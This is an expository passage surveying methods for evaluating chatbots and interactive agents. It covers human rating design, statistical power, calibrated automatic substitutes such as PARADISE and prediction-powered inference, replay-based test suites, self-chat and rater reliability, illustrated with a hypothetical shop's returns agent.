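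Critics first ask researchers to define what they measure. Howcroft and colleagues propose that every paper at least describe the system's task, input and output, name and define each quality evaluated, and give the rating scale and the exact instructions and questions. Ana's shop would have to state which entries in its records must be right before a return counts as resolved. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a template for recording such details, with multiple-choice answers where possible so that readers can compare experiments.

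Belz and colleagues want researchers to publish everything another team would need to repeat the experiment, including how many people took part, how they were recruited and trained, the outputs they saw and the interface they used. They also recommend testing whether a new method gives repeatable results before using it in a full study, and then standardising the methods that do, so that each new study doesn't have to test them again.

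The number of ratings needs a justification too. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on the problems of evaluation, published between 1981 and 2024. One remedy it collects is a power calculation, which works out in advance how much data a study needs. Small samples often miss real differences, and they exaggerate the ones they do detect. Other remedies include pilot studies and preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. Dhar and colleagues also found that institutions' checklists for researchers leave out many of the recurring problems.

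In ConvAI2, third and fourth place were 0.11 points apart. Under the assumptions Finch and colleagues made for their own study, a power calculation shows that confirming a difference that small would take about 1,300 conversations per chatbot, but the organisers had 100. The effort of collecting conversations limits how finely people can rank systems of similar quality. Providing definitions and saving files takes much less work, so effort does not excuse leaving them out.

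## The case for tested substitutes

A shop that changes its returns agent every week cannot have people hold 1,300 conversations with each version. Some researchers therefore want to keep human judgement as the standard but use it to calibrate a cheaper measure. People's judgements show how the substitute errs, and the substitute is then used for most evaluations. It might be a formula applied to conversation logs, a language-model judge, a simulated user, or recorded scenarios like those in DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite for agents in a 3D world.

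Developers often need results sooner than human raters can provide them. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes manual annotation as too slow for continuous evaluation during post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a trained model's behaviour. A fixed program can also rerun an identical test, whereas a new group of raters would have different tastes. Expert raters are scarcer than ordinary ones. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested language models on business executives' decisions, notes that adding newer models to such a study gradually becomes impractical as the organisers lose access to the experts who took part. To include a newer model, they would have to repeat the whole study.

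Deriu and colleagues say a substitute should run automatically, give the same result each time, correlate with human judgement, distinguish between systems, and show which features of a system affect its quality. They found no procedure that met all five requirements.

### Predicting satisfaction from the logs

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, started from an earlier comparison of two telephone agents that gave train times. Agent A asked callers to confirm what it had heard, while Agent B moved on to the next question and left callers to object if it had misheard. Agent A completed more enquiries, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and nobody could say which mattered more. Walker and colleagues proposed letting users' satisfaction decide, with this formula:

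Performance = a × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Kappa (κ) measures task success. The evaluator lists the facts that a scenario requires the user and agent to exchange, such as the departure city, and compares them with the facts they did exchange. Kappa is the agreement between the two lists, corrected for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha is, so 1 means complete success. Each c is a cost, such as the number of turns or of repairs (utterances used to clear up a misunderstanding), and Σ is the sum of the weighted costs. N converts a measure to the number of standard deviations above or below its mean, which puts counts, seconds and kappa on one scale.

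Users fill in a satisfaction survey after a set of conversations. The evaluator then uses linear regression to find the weights a and w that best predict the users' answers from the logged measures.

Suppose Ana's shop has done this and is comparing two versions of its agent, a cautious one that confirms every detail and a quick one. All the numbers here are invented.

| Measure | Weight | Mean (standard deviation) | Cautious version | Quick version |
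|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.5 | 0.80 (0.20) | 0.90, so N = 0.5 | 0.76, so N = −0.2 |
| Repairs | 0.4 | 2 (2) | 3, so N = 0.5 | 1, so N = −0.5 |
| Turns | 0.1 | 8 (4) | 14, so N = 1.5 | 6, so N = −0.5 |

The cautious version scores 0.25 − 0.20 − 0.15 = −0.10, and the quick version scores −0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.15. The quick version scores higher even though it gets more returns wrong, because these customers dislike repeating themselves. Walker and colleagues got a similar result in their illustration, which also used hypothetical data. Agent B scored higher despite completing fewer tasks, though with only 16 users the difference was not statistically significant.

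They write that once the evaluator has the weights, "user satisfaction ratings no longer need to be collected", since the evaluator can predict them from the logs. They also warn against applying one set of weights to other agents or tasks before researchers have refitted the formula on many agents and tasks.

The formula inherits any fault in the survey. If many customers, like Ana, are satisfied only because they do not know where their refund went, success will have little bearing on satisfaction and the regression will give it a small weight. Kappa also treats all correct answers as equal, so an agent gets no credit for suggesting an express train over a slow one. Open chat has no list of required facts. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), PARADISE remained a common baseline, but evaluators used it much less in practice because sophisticated chatbots had become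 too complex for it.

### Correcting a large automatic sample with a small human one

PARADISE gives no warning when its weights go out of date. A newer method, prediction-powered inference, avoids this by including some human judgements in every evaluation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data in general. For an average score, it works like this:

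estimate = substitute's mean on the large sample + mean of (human − substitute) on the checked sample

Suppose an automatic checker passes 74% of 1,000 conversations with the shop's agent. People judge another 100 conversations, drawn at random from the same customers, and pass 66%. The checker passes 75% of those 100, nine points more than people do, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 is 74 − 9 = 65%. We can also get 65% by subtracting one point from the human figure of 66%, because the checker's pass rates (75% against 74%) suggest that the conversations people judged were slightly easier than the rest.

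*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the PPI formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. The correction removes the checker's average error, however bad the checker is, as long as the conversations people check are a random sample of the kind the shop wants to know about. If people checked only the conversations that led to complaints, the correction would be wrong.

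How much the checker helps depends on how closely it tracks the human verdicts from one conversation to the next. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% margin of error as

±1.96 × √(variance of (substitute − human) / n + variance of substitute / N)

where n is the number of checked conversations and N is the number in the large sample. With 100 human verdicts and no checker, the shop's margin would be 9.3 points either way. Suppose the checker and the people disagree on only nine conversations, all of which the checker passes and the people fail. The margin then shrinks to 6.2 points, which people alone could match only by judging about 220 conversations.

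Now suppose the checker and people disagree on 39 conversations. The checker passes 24 that people fail and fails 15 that people pass. Its average error is still nine points and the estimate is still 65%, but the margin grows to 12.4 points. The shop would have done better to ignore the checker, because its 61% agreement with people is barely above the 58% expected by chance.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with an adjustable weight on the substitute's scores. In the bad case the best weight is close to zero, which brings the margin back to about 9.3 points. The evaluator has to estimate that weight from the checked sample, which is difficult when the sample is small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed scores, the weighted method beats human ratings alone only if the correlation between substitute and human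 scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked conversations. This threshold is 0.10 for 100 conversations and 0.35 for ten.

Leaving out the correction is riskier. Using the checker alone would have given the shop an estimate of 74% with a margin of 2.7 points, but that is a precise estimate of the checker's verdicts rather than of human judgments. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this risk on machine-translation data that had complete human scores. They repeatedly hid most of those scores and estimated the gap between two systems from the remaining data. When they used a language-model metric alone, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

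The savings are often modest. Gao and colleagues show that when automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.3 therefore saves 9% of the ratings, and halving the number of ratings requires a correlation of about 0.71. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had used an equivalent method on summaries and answers to questions, and it cut costs by only 7% to 13%. The metrics of the time were weak, and the human ratings were noisy. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that even with a perfect metric, they would have needed about a third of the ratings. Better human ratings, which critics of current practice want for their own sake, would therefore make substitutes more useful.

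### When the systems change

A substitute that tracks human judgement on last year's systems may not do so on this year's. Its error can vary from system to system, which can change their ranking, whereas an error of the same size for every system would not. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a model supplies the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions. Every system under test correctly answers all the questions that model gets right, plus some it gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers contradicts the key and is marked wrong, so the best system finishes last. Real rankings are rarely this bad. When Dorner and colleagues had a model with 79% accuracy mark ten leading models of 2024 on a knowledge test, the order was badly scrambled but not reversed.

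*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that judges trained on the responses of current models handled older models fairly easily, but that most had difficulty with newer models, which are the ones developers mostly want to evaluate.

Human checks of an old agent do not help correct the checker's score for a new one. Suppose the checker gives the shop's new agent 80%, and the shop subtracts the nine points it measured on the old agent to get 71%, an apparent gain of six points. If the checker overrates the new agent by 15 points, perhaps because that agent writes more confidently, the true figure is 65% and nothing has improved. Mozer shows that pooling the checked cases from two groups into a single correction leaves a similar bias, equal to the difference between the groups' average errors, and that more checking does not reduce it. The remedy is to correct each group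 separately, which here means each agent. The checker can also change. Mozer points out that companies often update their language models without notice, so a model with the same name may apply a different standard a month later.

### When the measure becomes the target

When developers tune a system to raise its score, the score can stop reflecting quality. Chaganty and colleagues describe a summarisation competition in which teams tuned their systems to ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, until their scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but human raters saw hardly any improvement.

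In Chaganty's data on question answering, ROUGE ranked whole systems much as people did, but its correlation with human judgments of one system's individual answers was only 0.31. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 815 were correct but had a low ROUGE score. A developer could therefore raise the score by rewording answers that were already correct, while real improvements might not raise it.

The same could happen with PARADISE. Its weights come from conversations in which nobody was trying to reduce length or the other quantities it penalizes. Short conversations may have pleased customers because their problems were simple, and an agent that rushes customers will not please them in the same way. Kappa would reflect some of this, but only for the facts on the evaluator's list.

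Human ratings can also rise without the system becoming more useful, as when the persona in Jones and Bergen's Turing test raised GPT-4.5's win rate. But live ratings are slow and expensive, which limits how many changes a developer can try against them. An automatic score costs almost nothing, so a developer can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that exploit its errors.

### Recalibration and its price

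Defenders of substitutes answer both objections with repeated recalibration, in which people check a fresh random sample from each new version. If the new agent has learned to get inflated scores from the checker, the gap between the checker's scores and people's scores widens, and the correction subtracts that gap. But this corrects the estimate only for the version that people check. The developer has already chosen that version from hundreds of unchecked ones, and it may be the one the checker overrated most.

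The amount of human checking needed depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose the shop has the good checker from the earlier example, which disagreed with people on nine conversations in 100, and wants to compare two versions of its agent to within five points. With 10,000 automatically scored conversations per version, people would need to check about 270 from each, compared with 690 without the checker. At an assumed three minutes per conversation, that is about 13 hours of reading per version instead of 34. A shop with a new version every week would need more than a day of someone's time each week, so it might check only the versions it is seriously considering for release.

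Translation researchers can make human evaluation less expensive by having both systems translate the same sentences. Gao and colleagues found that this almost always made comparisons more precise, because a difficult sentence then affects both systems. Two versions of a shop's agent cannot have the same conversation with Ana, but an evaluator can at least give both the same scenarios.

Substitutes save the least human labeling on the newest and best systems. Dorner and colleagues proved that for pass-or-fail scores, if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited automatic scores. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The shop's checker can avoid this limit because reading the refund records is easier than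 handling the return. A checker that has to judge medical advice or a business decision may have no such advantage. Recalibrating it also takes more of the experts' time, and if the original experts have moved on, their replacements may calibrate it to a different standard.

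## Does the rater have to take part in the conversation?

Recalibration takes less of people's time if they judge recorded conversations instead of holding each one themselves. Most people read a chat faster than they could conduct it, several raters can judge the same one, and they can compare it with another system's chat months later. But a reader has to guess what the participant wanted and how the replies came across. How much this matters depends on what the rater is asked to judge and how much of the exchange the recording preserves.

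### Live evaluation in the Playhouse

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, compared live and recorded evaluation in the Playhouse, a simulated house with several rooms, furniture and movable objects. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers. The team had nearly three years' worth of games between people, and trained agents to act as solver mainly by having them imitate these games.

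Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, treat live play with a human setter as the gold standard but describe it as slow and hard to interpret. Each episode lasted five minutes and contained an average of 3.5 instructions. The team collected about 2,200 episodes per agent, or about 183 hours of play.

Because setters chose their own instructions, no two agents faced the same test. Scores varied between participants, and between sessions with the same participant. People also gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. After watching an agent fail to find a candle, for example, a setter may ask it to pick up a ball directly in front of it. This raises the weak agent's success rate and narrows the gap between it and a better agent.

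The team also had two automatic measures. One was the log probability the agent assigned to the actions that people took in recorded games. This measure weights every action equally, so a decisive grasp counts no more than one of the many moments when the player did nothing. The other was a set of scripted tasks, in which a program gives the instruction and checks the result. Someone has to define success for each task in advance, including how high an object must rise to count as lifted. Answers to open questions such as "what are you looking at right now" are also hard for a program to check.

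### Replaying the start and handing over

The team's solution, the Standardised Test Suite, puts every agent in the same situations but still has people judge the results. The researchers chose 160 scenarios, ten in each of 16 categories, from a month of games between people, which they had kept out of the training data.

Each scenario begins with a replay, in which the agent sees what the human solver saw and the software forces it to make the same movements. At a chosen point, such as just after the instruction, the agent takes over for a fixed time and the software records what it does. Each agent attempts every scenario ten times, producing 1,600 recordings. Annotators watch the videos, where they can skip forwards and back, and mark the first moment of success or failure. The agent's score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

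In one scenario, the setter says "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". One agent picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a cushion. That counts as a failure, but the video shows researchers which parts of the instruction the agent understood.

This method needed less than a sixth of the human time that live evaluation did. If live evaluation took 183 hours, this method would take about 30. The team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer annotators.

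The suite's ranking of agents also matched the live ranking better than the automatic measures did. Its Spearman rank correlation with live evaluation was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the scripted tasks and 0.46 for log probabilities. Judging by the significance levels reported for the two lower figures, the team compared only about 20 agents. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval around 0.81 runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.92, which includes 0.64, so the suite's lead over the scripted tasks is less certain than it looks.

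The annotators were right close to 90% of the time on reference episodes with known answers. The average human player scored only about 73% on the suite, though practised players can get close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 failed human attempts and found that the player was at fault in 59, including 25 where the player had not attempted the task at all. The other 41 were due to problems with judging. Some annotators marked a success as a failure or applied very strict criteria, and some cases were ambiguous. An agent that scores 73% has therefore matched a rather careless group of players whose attempts were imperfectly marked.

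### What happens after the handover

The suite's main limitation is that the setter does nothing once the agent takes over. The original setter was responding to a human solver, so replaying those responses would make little sense if the agent acted differently. The suite therefore can't test whether the agent can ask which candle the setter means and act on the answer, or hand the setter an object.

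Abramson and colleagues considered splitting a dialogue into several scenarios, each testing the agent's next turn. But every scenario would start from a point a competent human had reached, so the agent would never have to recover from its own earlier mistakes. If Ana's shop tested its agent this way, the shop could see what the agent asked after she mentioned the cracked lid, but not whether the agent used her reply.

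Recordings made offline can also hide how slowly an agent runs. Many of the team's agents ran at about half the speed that live play required. The largest was too slow for live evaluation, so the team could score it on the suite but could not check that score against live play.

The method also requires restoring the environment to its exact state at the handover. A simulator can do this, but the researchers thought it was probably impractical outside simulation. Using a physical robot would mean returning every object to the same position.

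An earlier paper from the same team, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), tested whether replayed instructions could replace live ones. The agent took instructions either from a human setter in real time or from a replay of a human setter's actions in an old game. The best agent succeeded in 59.0% of live episodes and 57.0% of replayed ones, and the four agents tested live ranked in much the same order both ways. The researchers suggest that live setters may have helped a little by keeping out of the agent's way.

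This result supports the use of replays, but it doesn't show whether participants and outsiders judge alike, because outside raters scored both conditions from recordings. The team also excluded two kinds of request from the replays, "hand me" and "do two things in a row", because they need a setter who responds. The close match therefore applies to tasks in which the setter can give an instruction without having to respond afterwards.

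### From single replies to whole conversations

In the Playhouse, a viewer can usually see whether the robot is on the bed. Chat rarely has such a definite outcome to check, and static evaluation, the most common way of judging chat from a record, shows raters only one of the system's replies.

Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) used both static and live evaluation on the same 12 chatbots (*Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*). The chatbots formed six pairs, each with a standard chatbot and a version with extra training to track the emotion and meaning of what the user said. In the live evaluation, people talked to a bot for at least three turns and rated it on five qualities. Across all 565 ratings, the versions with extra training scored significantly higher (p = 0.003).

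In the static evaluation, crowdworkers saw a snippet of existing dialogue and chose the better of two replies. In all six pairs, the versions with extra training won more often than they lost, but the margin was clear in only one. Between 27% and 39% of the judgments were ties. Agreement between raters was poor, with a median kappa of 0.18 on one source of dialogue and 0.12 on the other.

So both methods favoured the same versions. The comparison is also slightly biased toward live evaluation, because the researchers pooled all the live ratings for their significance test but reported the static results pair by pair. Still, one of their examples shows a problem that rating a single reply can miss. A bot answered "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which is reasonable on its own. In a live chat, the same bot had already told a sad user "i'm sorry, i'm sorry. i don't want to know."

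Someone who read that whole chat would notice the problem without having taken part. Smith and colleagues compared participants' judgments with those of people who read whole conversations. They used two chatbots that were identical except that one had been trained on dialogue. The table gives the trained bot's win rate on each of three questions.

| How people judged | Preference | Humanness | Interestingness |
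|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between two replies at each turn of their own chat | 93% | 93% | 85% |
| Chatted with one bot, then scored it | 71% | 73% | 70% |
| Read two chats that other people had held | 70% | 54% | 59% |
| Read two chats that the bots had held with themselves | 66% | 61% | 64% |

The top row suggests a large advantage for participants. The researchers suspect that replies which ignore the context are especially obvious to the person who just wrote the previous message. But those participants also saw the bots' replies side by side, and the researchers counted each chat as a win for the bot chosen on more turns, which exaggerates a consistent lead. Participants who scored one bot at a time separated the bots no better than readers did on preference, but more clearly on humanness, though with only about 70 ratings per bot.

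Readers had no such difficulty when one bot wrote longer replies than the other. They preferred that bot 77% of the time, slightly more often than participants who chose turn by turn (74%), because length is easy to see on the page.

### Systems that talk to themselves

If raters only read conversations, someone else has to talk to the system, unless the system writes both sides itself, which is called self-chat. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) had crowdworkers compare pairs of chats from seven chatbots, first using the bots' chats with people and then their self-chats.

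Six of the bots kept the same relative order, but the Hugging Face bot, the runner-up in ConvAI2, fell from fourth place to last because its conversations with itself quickly broke down. Human partners had presumably kept it on track by changing the subject or asking something new. Its fall alone lowers the rank correlation between the two orderings to 0.79.

Self-chat also made the bots easier to tell apart. Li and colleagues compared nine pairs of bots for which they had earlier ratings. Readers of self-chats found a significant difference in all nine pairs, while readers of chats with people found a significant difference in only three. A likely reason is that a weak bot in a self-chat also has a weak partner, so its faults build on each other. If so, some of the method's added sensitivity comes from a situation that users never meet.

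Li and colleagues therefore recommend self-chat for early development but advise caution about conclusions drawn from it. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), for example, used self-chats to choose between some model designs and settings, and chats with people for the final evaluation.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored conversations without a human reader. They fitted a formula to their live ratings, using features such as emotional tone and how often the bot asked questions, and applied it to 100 self-chats per bot. For each bot, they set the weights using only ratings of the other bots. The predicted scores correlated with live quality ratings at above 0.7 (Pearson), while the older automatic measures stayed below 0.5. They advise against training a bot directly on the formula in this form, and suggest scoring conversations between that bot and a different one instead.

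### When participants and outsiders disagree

Participants and outside raters can reach opposite verdicts because they experience different things. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 39 crowdworkers corrected summaries written by one of four GPT-3-era language models. Participants changed about 12 words per summary with TextDavinci and 16 with the smaller TextBabbage. Outside raters judged the original summaries and found 89% of TextBabbage's consistent with the source document, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. Both differences were statistically significant.

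TextBabbage copied long passages from the document, which made contradictions unlikely but apparently did not give participants the summary they wanted. Each model also received the participant's earlier corrections as examples. Over a session, TextDavinci's summaries needed less editing and TextBabbage's needed more. A rater who sees one summary at a time cannot observe this change. The two groups' results do not conflict, because the raters were checking accuracy and the participants' edits measured how much work was left.

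A similar split appeared when people used the models to write metaphors. Participants were most satisfied with TextDavinci, but outside raters gave the sentences written with it the joint lowest marks. Only 32 people took part, and none of these differences was significant.

Participants can also be worse judges than outsiders. Lee and colleagues had 350 crowdworkers solve crosswords with help from one of several language models. The crowdworkers rated TextDavinci the most helpful on all five puzzles, but its users got significantly more letters right on only one, and on another they did worse than users of other models. The researchers suspect that people mistook fluent, confident wrong answers for help. An outsider with the solution would have caught those errors.

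Taking part makes judging harder in other ways too. *Spot The Bot* (2020) points out that conversing and rating at the same time puts participants under considerable mental strain. Smith and colleagues compared participants' final scores with their marks for each turn, and found that later turns tended to count for more. Someone rating from a transcript can reread the early turns before deciding.

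### Which qualities a reader can judge

Müller and colleagues asked which impressions of a dialogue its readers share. Raters read film-recommendation dialogues from a set of 200 and filled in a questionnaire with 18 items, such as trust, ease of use and novelty. The questionnaire was designed for people who have used such a system, and the raters had to answer as if they were the person looking for a film. The researchers collected 1,053 sets of ratings, about five per dialogue.

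When the ratings for each dialogue were averaged, recommendation accuracy and satisfaction tied as the most reliable items, followed by usefulness (0.67). Humanness was the least reliable, and rapport (0.47) was the second least. By the study's guidelines, reliability was moderate for 15 of the 18 items, poor for three and good for none. These figures adjust for some raters being stricter than others. Without that adjustment, estimated reliability fell to zero for every item except transparency.

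Ratings on the 18 items also overlapped. Raters who thought a dialogue had gone well tended to give it high marks for satisfaction, trust, and willingness to use the system or buy what it recommended, a pattern psychologists call a halo effect. Ratings of humanness and rapport were distinct from this general impression, but readers agreed least on those items. Müller and colleagues recommend asking readers about a small core of qualities, such as satisfaction and usefulness.

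The study did not compare the readers' answers with those of the original film-seekers, so readers who agreed that someone was satisfied may still have been wrong. Most readers would probably conclude from Ana's thanks at the end of her chat that she was satisfied, and they would be right, but a customer who had given up might also have typed "thanks".

Evaluators have good reason to judge humanness only in live conversations, because readers agreed poorly about it and, in Smith's comparison, distinguished the two bots less well than participants did. *HAL* (2026), which describes a method for training models to sound more human, used 326 live comparisons in which people talked to two models side by side and chose the one that felt more human. However, the participants played fictional clinicians, so they were not judging a conversation they needed for themselves.

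An outside rater can judge a definite result, such as an object on a bed or a refund on a card, from a recording, and may be the better judge if they have access to the records. They can also spot repetition and contradiction, provided they see the whole conversation and the system was talking to a person. The effort a system saves and the rapport it builds are much harder to judge from a recording. An outside rater can count how many times Ana had to explain the cracked lid, but the shop has to ask her whether repeating herself put her off using the agent again.

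## Which rating task gives repeatable results?

If Ana's shop asks about her chat, it can ask for a score from 1 to 5, offer a line from 0 to 100, or have someone compare her chat with another. Several teams have tested how much this choice matters by keeping the chatbots fixed and varying the rating task. Nearly all of those chatbots date from before 2023 and are obsolete, so it no longer matters which of them won. The findings about raters still apply, because raters still differ in severity and still respond to the length of a reply.

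### Five methods, three pairs of chatbots

Smith and colleagues used five rating methods. In four of them, raters judged either one chatbot at a time or two against each other, and they judged either each reply or the whole conversation. In the fifth, raters compared self-chats, in which a chatbot talks to itself, instead of chats with people.

The researchers used BlenderBot, an open-chat system from Facebook's AI laboratory. They compared a strong version that had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to three others. One was identical but had no minimum reply length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one was not trained on dialogue. To turn separate scores into win rates, they paired random ratings of the strong version with random ratings of another version and counted how often the strong version's was higher. The table gives the strong version's win rates,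 averaged over the questions about preference, humanness and interestingness.

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies at each turn | 79% | 53% | 90% |
| Choice between two chats with people | 80% | 59% | 61% |
| Choice between two self-chats | 79% | 56% | 64% |
| Yes-or-no mark for each reply | 56% | 55% | 62% |
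| Score from 1 to 5 for the whole chat | 61% | 63% | 71% |

No method had the highest win rate in every column. The comparisons were best at detecting differences in reply length, which is hard to judge with only one chatbot in view. Turn-by-turn choices were best at detecting the lack of dialogue training. The effect of model size was small, and judgements of whole conversations detected it slightly better than judgements of single replies. Smith and colleagues warn that three pairs are too few to support a general rule. They also tried combining turn-by-turn choices with comparisons of self-chats, but this compromise did not beat the best single method on any pair.

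A higher win rate is not necessarily more accurate. The researchers expected the strong version to be better and treated the method that favoured it most as the most sensitive. That is reasonable when comparing dialogue training but doubtful when comparing length. Users normally see one reply at a time, so a side-by-side display may exaggerate a preference they would hardly notice in use. Some raters chose the shorter replies and explained their choice with words such as "simple" and "direct".

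To check repeatability, Smith and colleagues split their data into blocks of 45 minutes of crowdwork and calculated a win rate for each block. The standard deviation across blocks was 6 to 9 percentage points for self-chat comparisons. It was 14 to 16 points for whole-chat scores, largely because each chat yields only one score, so a block contains few scores. For turn-by-turn choices, it was 8 to 11 points when every turn counted separately and 13 to 24 points when the chatbot chosen on more turns won the whole chat. The 90% in the table was calculated the second way.

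### Yes-or-no labels against scores and comparisons

Finch and colleagues collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, then had outside raters judge them. The raters labelled each reply for 16 behaviours, rated each reply and each whole conversation on Likert scales, and compared pairs of conversations. The ratings and comparisons covered the eight qualities that Finch and Choi had proposed.

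In the first of several pilots, annotators had to keep four to nine labels in mind at once, and alpha was only 0.18. The researchers then split the work into smaller tasks of one to four related labels, and alpha rose to 0.49. Some of that gain came from a change of annotators, but among annotators with graduate-level education, alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

For the final study, the researchers wrote training conversations based on the mistakes that pilot annotators had made. Raters qualified for a task if they made mistakes on at most two turns of the last training conversation, or at most one turn for the labels "antisocial" and "uninterpretable". It is unclear whether this screening helped, since in a small pilot with four undergraduates, alpha was 0.43 for everyone and 0.45 for those who passed.

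The researchers had more difficulty finding raters who would do the work. They gave a trial batch of five conversations to students, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and annotators whom the company Surge HQ had chosen for their past performance. After two weeks, only the Surge HQ annotators had finished. Too few students took part, and many Mechanical Turk workers failed the training. The Surge HQ annotators also earned about $20 an hour, twice as much as the others, so pay may explain part of the difference. The published reliability figures therefore come from selected and relatively well-paid annotators.

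A second rater judged 100 of the conversations, and Finch and colleagues found higher agreement on most behaviour labels than on most ratings or comparisons. Two follow-up papers on the same conversations give figures. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports that the company's annotators reached alphas of 0.13 to 0.41 for whole-conversation ratings and 0.10 to 0.51 for comparisons. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) covers the nine labels that had been most informative about quality. Pairs of raters gave the same mark on 77% to 95% of replies, depending on the label. Given how often raters used each label, those rates imply alphas from roughly 0.41 for "self contradiction" to 0.65 for "incorrect fact".

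Agreement of this kind is still weak evidence about a single reply. Raters agreed on "ignore" for 92% of replies, mainly because both usually left the reply unmarked. When one rater marked a reply as "ignore", the other did too only about 62% of the time, and for "self contradiction" only 44%. The labels can be used to estimate how often a system's replies contain a fault, but a second rater would not have marked many of the individual replies that the first did.

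To test sensitivity, Finch and colleagues took 32 conversations per chatbot and counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each measure could separate. On average, a behaviour label separated 3.3 pairs, a per-reply rating almost exactly as many, a whole-conversation rating 2.3, and a comparison 0.8. The labels ranged widely, from "incorrect fact", which separated all six pairs, to "antisocial", which separated none because these chatbots were hardly ever offensive. "Self contradiction" separated five, whereas Likert ratings of consistency separated only two. Using equal numbers of conversations favours the labels, since applying all 16 to a conversation takes about nine times as long as rating the whole conversation on the eight qualities.

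The poor result for comparisons is partly due to the small sample. With 32 comparisons and no ties, one chatbot has to win at least 23 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Smith and colleagues had an average of 324 comparisons per question, against 68 whole-chat scores. They could collect so many because the same conversation can be used in several comparisons. For example, 20 chats from each of two systems make 400 different pairs. Finch and colleagues used each conversation in only one pair. Reuse reduces the number of conversations needed, but if one system's 20 chats happen to be unusual, all 400 comparisons will be affected.

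The behaviour labels also best predicted the quality ratings the students gave after their own chats. Irrelevant replies, failures of empathy and breaches of common sense were closely related to those ratings, while displays of knowledge were not. Finch and colleagues nevertheless think a single Likert rating of the whole conversation may be the most economical way to measure overall quality. They recommend the labels for finding out what a system does well or badly.

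### What happens when the raters change

Finch and colleagues found that results from comparisons changed more than results from absolute ratings when a different group did the rating. One might have expected the opposite, because psychological research cited by Smith and colleagues indicates that people judge differences more reliably than absolute levels.

They used judgements from the students who had held the conversations, other students, the company's annotators and three chatbot developers. Whichever task they used, two groups rarely agreed closely about individual conversations. The gaps between chatbots were steadier across groups. Excluding the developers, the gaps in Likert ratings seldom changed by more than 0.2 standard deviations from one group to another. The equivalent measure for comparisons changed more.

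Some of this instability may be sampling error, since every group made fewer comparisons than ratings. In both tasks, the developers saw larger differences between the chatbots than anyone else did. There were only three developers, so this could reflect personal taste as much as expertise, but the researchers advise against using developers to predict what lay people will think.

### A finer scale and a deliberately broken chatbot

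Ji and colleagues designed their 0-to-100 rating task to deal with two known problems, severity and carelessness. They handled severity by subtracting each rater's own average from every score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. Suppose one rater averages 40 and another 80, both with a standard deviation of 10. If the first gives chatbot A a 55 and the second gives chatbot B an 85, the adjusted scores are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. A therefore ranks above B after the adjustment, even though its raw score is 30 points lower.

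This correction assumes that raters talked to chatbots of similar average quality. Each rater talked to five of the ten chatbots, chosen at random. A rater who drew the five worst would give a low average score because those chatbots were worse, and the correction would wrongly raise their scores. Random assignment makes these errors cancel out over many raters.

To catch careless raters, Ji and colleagues added a sixth conversation, with a deliberately broken chatbot. It picked replies at random from old dialogues and replaced a stretch of words in each reply with words from somewhere else. Raters passed only if they scored the genuine chatbots significantly higher than the broken one. A more common check, in which people rate an example known to be good, passes anyone who rates everything highly. Including a broken chatbot catches these people without requiring raters to agree about the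 genuine chatbots.

About 30% of workers failed the check in the first run and 44% in the second. When two workers had both failed, their scores were almost uncorrelated.

The two runs' overall scores correlated at 0.969, but with only ten chatbots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.99. A gap between two groups of chatbots could also explain much of the correlation. In the first run, six chatbots had standardised scores between 0.17 and 0.53, and the other four had scores between −0.24 and −0.09. If a second run had kept the two groups apart but shuffled the scores within each, the correlation would still have averaged 0.84.

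A developer choosing between similar systems learns more from repeated tests of individual pairs. At the 5% significance level, the runs gave the same result for 82% of the 45 pairs, so about eight results changed. Scores for how robotic a chatbot seemed correlated at only 0.646 between runs, compared with about 0.9 or more for each of the other six statements. The method consistently separates good chatbots from bad ones, but a second run could easily change the order of two chatbots with similar scores.

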